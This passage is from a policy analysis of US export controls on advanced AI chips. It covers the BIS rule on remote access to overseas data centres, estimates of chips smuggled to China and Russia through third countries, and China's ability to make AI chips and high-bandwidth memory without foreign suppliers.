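The rule controls the supply of chips to companies that rent them out, but it does not ban the rental itself. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The requirement applies worldwide, so it covers the European providers that Moonshot approached. It also applies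 when a data centre that bought its chips for other customers later starts providing "significant" compute to Chinese ones, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. The equivalent number of B300s depends on the number format used to calculate TPP. US rules use whichever format gives a chip its highest TPP, and Nvidia built the B300 to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic.

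| Chip and format | Trillion operations per second × bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300, 8-bit | about 5,000 × 8 | about 40,000 | about 300 |
| B300, 4-bit | about 15,000 × 4 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

The limit for B300s is therefore around 200 chips, or 25 eight-chip servers. INF Tech's cluster is nearly eight times the threshold, and Tencent's is about 50 times.

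With a data centre just under the limit, at 758 H100s, a developer could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months, fine-tune existing models or serve a modest number of customers. A training run of 10^26 calculations would take more than ten years on the same chips.

The rule applies the threshold to the combined total of "linked data centres", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A company could still stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. That might work well for inference, where each site can answer its own users, but it would work poorly for training one large model, because chips in different buildings could not exchange data fast enough.

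Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat works because operators need new chips every year or two to stay competitive. Operators that plan to keep using their existing chips, or to leave the business, have less to fear.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. ByteDance and Alibaba, which are among the largest renters, run some of the biggest recommender systems in the world. They can still lawfully rent large numbers of chips for that purpose, and the same chips can train a language model.

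Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they report to BIS, which they must do monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Oracle can therefore send chips to its own site in Johor without this country licence, but it still needs a licence under the remote-access rule to use them for ByteDance above the threshold.

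Operators may also have to worry about rentals they made before November. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of those earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If BIS acts on them, companies that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 could have to defend deals they thought were lawful.

### The first weeks

Moonshot responded within the week of the announcement by dropping a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At late November's hourly price, that money would have rented about 2,400 B300 chips for a year, roughly twelve times the threshold.

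Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This is the clearest sign so far of how much a leading Chinese developer depends on renting. But the forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cut-off, which had not happened, and a company hoping for a licence has some reason to stress how much it needs one. Moonshot may also have access to chips in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract for 32 such servers, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

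One person with knowledge of the project said the new rule could push the launch of Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, from the end of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule would explain at most part of that delay, since Z.AI had already fallen behind with the model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

Financing for data centres in Malaysia began to decline before the rule appeared. Teoh reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stopped by 13 November, amid an investigation into chip smuggling and talk of new American controls. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Some of that capacity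 may never have been firm. The former manager said that operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in the hope of Chinese demand, because the possible profit outweighed the penalty for not using it.

Data centres in the region have started looking for American customers instead. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent, to $7.19, between the end of October and late November. Losing a large group of customers would lower prices, but one month of prices is too little to show that the rule caused the drop. If the drop lasts, some of the compute that Chinese companies give up will go to their American competitors at a lower price.

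The host governments have so far chosen to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. Days earlier, the government had said it was considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips they use (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies, including Speedmatrix. In response, Malaysia instructed its investment agency to tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. Singapore was more guarded, saying that it was studying the details (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

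Both governments have good reason to comply with American demands. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Chinese suppliers could not yet replace the American chips, and Noah Tan reports that they face a severe shortage of AI chips for export. He also warns that strict American demands could push Southeast Asia towards Chinese technology once there is enough of it to buy.

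### Can the United States enforce it?

Checking who is behind a rental is much harder than counting chips at a port. Six months before the rule, Noah Tan listed the likely ways to evade such checks: shell companies that hide the real owner, virtual private networks that disguise a user's location, and training jobs split between clusters so that no provider sees the whole job. Most of the checking would fall to the cloud companies, which lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away. US government auditors had already found that the controls on physical chips were stretching BIS's resources.

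These tricks work better for small customers than for large ones. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in one place for weeks, and few operators in Southeast Asia can offer that. Those operators know who their biggest tenants are and depend on Nvidia for their next generation of chips. The rule will probably work reasonably well against clusters on the scale of Tencent's, but much less well against a few hundred chips rented through an intermediary. For large clusters, the main weakness is the recommender exemption, since an operator would have to look at what its customer is running to know whether the exemption applies. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor this, partly for privacy reasons.

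BIS also has to decide how strictly to review licence applications, and Beijing can retaliate against a strict policy. When Washington extended its controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year.

Congress is also working on tighter controls. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The text includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress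 was on track to pass them within days.

None of the three bills is mainly about renting. As first introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, the Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location verification. A location check can show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not that someone in Beijing is using it remotely.

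A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat remote use as an export, which would give BIS power over data centres in the United States as well. The House had passed it by May 2026, but AIAIAI.FYI does not list it among the measures in the defence bill. The November rule covers only data centres overseas, so a Chinese company that loses its cluster in Johor could still try to rent one in Texas. Noah Tan thinks Chinese companies have so far preferred third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

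## How many restricted chips reach China and Russia through third countries?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the top of the range, China would have got more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own chipmakers combined.

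There seems to be no comparable estimate for Russia. However, a single Indian exporter may have sent the country several times the AI compute of Russia's best-known pre-war machines in 2024.

### Two ways of counting smuggled chips

Every chip smuggled into China has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold to a buyer there. Epoch AI modelled these two steps separately and expected the results to roughly agree.

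The first model starts from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out failed attempts. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this figure because courts have not yet ruled on most of the cases, and a chip missing from a data centre in Malaysia may never have reached China. It assumes that the reports are about 80 per cent accurate. It also counts between half and all of the servers in the alleged Supermicro plot, and between none and all of the chips that seem to be missing from the Singapore company Megaspeed.

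Epoch AI then scales the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

smuggled compute = credible cases ÷ share of smuggling detected

Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the trade. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It gives the 90 per cent range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

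In a rough calculation, the midpoints of Epoch AI's discounts leave about 150,000 H100e of credible cases. The total would be about 190,000 if those cases are 80 per cent of the trade, 600,000 if they are a quarter, and 1.5 million if they are a tenth. The full model has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the share of the trade that these cases represent, which nobody has measured.

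The second model is based on chip sales in China, where the trade is easier to observe because selling the chips is legal. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI uses a method from CNAS, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for companies that arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

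Epoch AI's final figure is a weighted average of the two models' simulated results. Averaging narrows the interval, so its low end is 290,000, while the low ends of the separate models are 180,000 and 230,000. The narrower interval is justified only if the two models' errors are largely independent, but both models use some of the same cases. Someone who trusts only one of the models should use that model's wider range.

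### How the estimates compare

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e through 2025 | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure for 2024, with each chip counted as roughly one H100e.

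The estimates differ more on which chips the smugglers carried than on how many. Epoch AI's chip count for the two years is about a quarter higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk counts combined, but its total in H100e is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are worth about 2.5 H100e each. A mid-2025 Financial Times investigation gives that assumption some support. It found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was widely available in China and the most sought-after chip on the market.

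The rough agreement among the three is weak evidence that they are right, because their methods overlap and they all depend on a few newspaper investigations.

### Trade and procurement records

Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the maker's prices in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. It would buy fewer if the declared values included a smuggler's markup.

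Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, and part of the gap has innocent explanations. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while the exporting country records where it believes they are going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore count as a Malaysian import in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new capacity in Johor, Malaysia, can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month. The trade totals also don't show which chips the servers contained.

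C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit networks through public records, found 50 individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or perhaps 750 H100e at the price used above. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate, so the study is much better evidence of the routes than of the quantity. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

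C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives examples involving only a few chips each. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s, and a maritime university invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help operate a container terminal remotely. The A100 and A800 were both once legal to sell in China, so some of these chips could be old or second-hand stock.

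### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors alleged that the servers were routed through a company in Southeast Asia, and that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants went to China. The only amount they specified as reaching China was $510 million worth, in April and May 2025.

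Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang is a fugitive, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but it doesn't establish whether Liaw took part or how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

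Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, which Epoch AI estimates have the computing power of about 111,000 H100e, could be in China, in storage or somewhere the count missed. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in November Megaspeed announced an audit of all its restricted chips, which may narrow down where the missing ones are.

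On 8 December 2026 prosecutors publicly tied Megaspeed to smuggling, apparently for the first time. They added a third current defendant to the Supermicro case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese national whom they accuse of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating their shipment to China (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). One alleged recipient is a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. Shao is also a fugitive, so these claims may not be tested at trial for a long time.

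Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, and a Justice Department official said in December that there was no evidence of any by the company or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang had previously denied that chips were being diverted, but he told a Senate committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

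The new charges also raise the possibility that Epoch AI counted some chips twice. Its list treats Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but some of the Supermicro servers could have been among Megaspeed's missing chips. Together, the two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged smuggling in the list. Leaving Megaspeed out altogether would lower the rough total above from about 600,000 H100e to about 440,000.

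Court cases provide firmer evidence, but for far smaller quantities. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a scheme had sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Other attempts failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, until a company's compliance checks stopped the purchase.

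### What smuggled chips lack

Nvidia provides no service or support for diverted systems. A buyer with a few servers can probably manage without support, but faults become more frequent and harder to trace in a cluster of thousands of chips. Nvidia calls unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure", though it has an interest in playing down the trade.

Smuggled chips also cost more. An industry executive put the markup at 30 to 50 per cent, according to Beven's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. In one deal that Epoch AI lists, buyers paid about 28 per cent more than the maker's price, and in another they paid roughly double.

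The bigger problem for a frontier developer is getting enough matching chips at once. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. If those 2,000 chips were H100s, they could repeat DeepSeek's disclosed training run for V3 in about two months, but a run of 10^26 calculations would take them four years. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips must combine many deliveries or rely on an operation the size of the alleged Supermicro scheme, and a few arrests can end that supply. Renting chips abroad avoids most of these problems.

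### AI chips and weapons parts in Russia

Most reports of Western chips reaching Russia are not about AI chips. Gerut reports that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72 per cent of them to the United States. Many such components are cheap, common parts, such as microcontrollers, which are also used in cars and household appliances. They can help guide a missile but can't train a language model. Most of the $8.8 billion of goods for military production that Russia imported from January to October 2023 can't train one either, and that total covers much more than chips.

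Weapons parts show which trade routes work. US Senate investigators found that American technology often reaches Russia through Chinese smuggling networks, and the United States has sanctioned many companies in Hong Kong for supplying Russia. A lawyer quoted by Gerut names Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as typical stops. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross the border without ordinary customs clearance. The number of AI chips taking each route is unknown, partly because customs categories group AI servers with other computers.

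The clearest evidence of AI chips reaching Russia comes from India. Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported $322 million of technology to Russia in 2024, much of it Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, according to trade data cited by Beven. That October, the United States sanctioned Shreya and several other Indian companies for re-exporting restricted chips.

The export total sets a rough upper limit on the number of chips, though it doesn't show which Nvidia chips the servers contained. Several of Epoch AI's cases imply a price of about $25,000 for each H100 in a server. At that price, $322 million would buy about 13,000. Even a quarter of that would be more than double the 1,400 H100e in the best-known Russian machines from before the war. If one developer had all 13,000 in one place, they could in theory complete a run of 10^26 calculations in a little over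 seven months, but servers bought through a trading company could just as easily go to many customers.

### What transit governments do about the trade

In the American and Singaporean cases, prosecutors charged people and companies and did not accuse any transit government of taking part. How transit governments respond to the trade depends largely on whether it breaks their own laws.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes companies that use fraud to get round them. It began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In a separate case, Singapore has charged five people, the latest of them in November 2026 over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's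 *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips. Prosecutors say servers in this case went on to Malaysia. Where they went after that was still unknown in 2025.

Nvidia's revenue figures overstate Singapore's importance as a transit point. Singapore accounted for nearly 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025, but Nvidia delivered fewer than 2 per cent of the chips it sold there to addresses in the country. Many customers pay through their Singapore offices and have the chips shipped elsewhere.

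Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force in March 2025 after Washington pressed the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Taiwan has gone further. In August 2026 its prosecutors indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, over illegal server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

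India and Hong Kong are more tolerant. After the United States sanctioned Indian companies in October 2024, India's foreign ministry said that, as it understood it, the companies had not broken Indian law. Hong Kong's government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries.

The United States has few officials to check where exported chips end up. In spring 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Beven. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 posts for BIS in 2027, which would double its export-control workforce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that even this increase would not fully close the enforcement gap.

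Under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips, though they must investigate warning signs. Foreign resellers are liable under the same rules, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that tracing chips through a foreign company may require access to its records and premises. American investigators may not get that access without help from the company's government.

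## Can China make AI chips without foreign suppliers?

China can design AI chips and make their logic dies, but it makes the dies with foreign machines, and it can't yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to a September study by Epoch AI. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the end of the study's ranges most favourable to Huawei, its output would be 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

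Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip has the computing power of about 3.9 H100s, compared with about 0.59 for Huawei's average Ascend chip.

No country politically close to China makes the parts and machines China lacks. All three major HBM makers are South Korean or American. Only ASML in the Netherlands and Canon and Nikon in Japan build commercially viable lithography machines, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. TSMC, Samsung and the American company Intel make the most advanced logic chips. Russia can offer some gases and metals for chipmaking, but none of these products.

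### Design

Design is the step in chipmaking where China depends least on foreign suppliers. American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence lead the market for chip-design software, but Huawei has kept producing new Ascend AI chips through years of US sanctions.

Supply problems have shaped the latest one, the Ascend 950. Its predecessor, the 910C, joined two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 uses two of about 400. Smaller dies waste less silicon, because a single defect can ruin a die and a large die is more likely to contain one:

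share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, about 18 per cent of the 910C's dies and 35 per cent of the 950's would work, so a wafer of 950 dies would yield about twice as much usable silicon as a wafer of 910C dies. The real figures are not public.

Huawei also split the 950 into two versions with the same logic. The 950PR is for reading a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement, so the chip can use slower memory. The 950DT is for training and for writing the answer, when the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. Its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR.

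### Logic

Many of the 910C's logic dies came from Taiwan. Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, mostly from ASML. The wavelength of DUV light is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern for a layer into several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and adds another chance of misalignment.

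SMIC's process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly two-to-one advantage until 2030, because SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20 per cent.

SMIC also needs machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers. The United States and Japan are the main foreign suppliers, and Chinese firms make a growing share.

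### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the hardest part for China to replace. To make it, a memory maker produces dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It etches tiny vertical holes through each die and fills them with metal to carry signals up and down. It then stacks the dies on a base die, which routes data in and out, and bonds them together.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has improved faster than many people expected. According to Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, in spring 2025 CXMT was reportedly planning HBM3 for 2026 and the better HBM3E for 2027. In August 2026, The Information reported in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that the company was already making small quantities of HBM3E.

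But only 20 to 30 per cent of that memory is usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, Popa (2026) reported in late October in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. At a yield of 25 per cent, CXMT has to process almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same output. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

China's access to foreign HBM therefore still matters a great deal. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the memory in each chip:

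| Source of memory | Chip | Number | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM made in China | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column assumes that each 950 is worth half an H100, as its 8-bit speed implies, and that the 910C accounts for the rest of the 880,000. On that basis, foreign HBM supports about 43 per cent of Huawei's compute in 2026 and Chinese HBM about 14 per cent.

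The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates what was left at the start of 2026 as follows:

1. The stacks held 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in all. Huawei got an assumed 80 per cent, or 166 million.
2. Huawei's chips from late 2024 and 2025 contained about 97 million gigabytes. If a fifth of the memory was lost in packaging, they used up about 122 million.
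3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes, after the same losses, is enough for about 280,000 of the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes.

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because HBM smuggled in 2025 would have left more of the stockpile unused. Its smuggling estimate, which it calls "highly speculative", treats unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products as payment for smuggled memory.

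The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 now looks too high. CXMT expected to begin limited HBM3E production only in November or December, and Epoch AI's own model allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. On 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, though CXMT may have supplied some older HBM3 earlier in the year. If all 240,000 chips slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 760,000 H100e.

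A cluster built on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips began running in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). At September's price of more than 250,000 yuan per chip, that would buy fewer than 4,000 chips, even with nothing spent on buildings or networking.

Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that the price of a 950DT had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to about $37,000 or more, because high-bandwidth memory was scarce. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance per dollar. At the reported price, the B300 provides more than six times as much, although a Chinese company can't lawfully buy one at Nvidia's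 price.

### How foreign memory gets in

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which summarises an investigation by The Information, reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. It also describes a route that uses a gap in US rules, which ban exports of HBM on its own but restrict packaged chips based on their processors.

One smuggler's company designs processors that are too weak for data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory stacks to them. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops then heat the packages until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

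The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and doesn't show how much memory arrives this way. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. A broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, which suggests that smuggled HBM is scarce.

### Packaging and software

China is relatively strong in packaging. Chinese packaging firms such as JCET have experience and scale because foreign chip companies have sent them work for decades. China can still buy most of the machines that thin, align and bond dies, since export controls do not cover them. The suppliers include EV Group in Austria, Besi in the Netherlands, SUSS MicroTec in Germany and Disco in Japan. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last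 quarter.

Packaging HBM is harder than most of this work. It could limit supply even if CXMT makes good DRAM dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. The material between the dies has to carry away heat. SK Hynix spent several years developing its own with Namics, a Japanese company that supplies it exclusively. CXMT may have a Chinese supplier, but Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, expects the two companies to need years to reach a high yield.

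Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software is called CANN. Its main foreign inputs are open-source tools such as PyTorch, which anyone can download, so a foreign government can't easily cut them off. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

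Huawei has since made the 950 easier to program by adding hardware support for the way CUDA runs its calculations. The shortage of Nvidia chips may help too, because Chinese developers who have to use Ascends will find faults that Huawei can fix. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites a broker's note in which several developers say the 950DT can support training of models with 10 trillion parameters or more, though a finished model would be better evidence.

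### Why the bottleneck moves after 2028

How much compute Huawei can produce from Chinese HBM depends on how much memory it gets and how much arithmetic it pairs with each gigabyte. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia on both:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
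| Total compute (the two multiplied) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The 2026 figure is much higher than Nvidia's actual lead of about 26 times because it excludes Ascend chips that use foreign HBM or slower memory.

The gap in usable HBM should narrow because CXMT is expanding fast. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures that put CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch also expects yields to improve. Until HBM supply catches up, Huawei can't make much use of a stronger logic die.

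The weakness of each Huawei chip will matter more by 2028, because Nvidia will have TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process and larger packages while SMIC will still be at 5 to 7 nanometres. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation, but it will have to do so mainly by putting more silicon in each package. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

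The ninefold figure for 2028 is uncertain. It is based on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip having 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Huawei could also put less memory beside each logic die, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, based on 35 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic for Nvidia's Rubin and 2 for Huawei's 950. Huawei's roadmap has changed slightly since that study. Its next chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It should be twice as fast as the 950, which would cut Nvidia's lead to about nine times.

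The source of its memory is less clear. Huawei will present its own HBM design at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). But a design doesn't show who will manufacture the memory, and Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory.

### What if Huawei gets ten times as much HBM?

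Epoch AI tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provide. Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM alone, and about 11 million with the smuggled memory added. That is still only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's expected output, because each Ascend chip would be as weak as before.

The study calls this amount of smuggling implausible, and recent prices make it even less plausible. The memory would cost over $40 billion at the assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, which implies about 2.7 billion gigabytes. HBM3E stacks usually hold 24 or 36 gigabytes, so at the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 a stack, the same amount would cost roughly $300 billion to $450 billion. Huawei would also need 11 times as many logic dies from SMIC.

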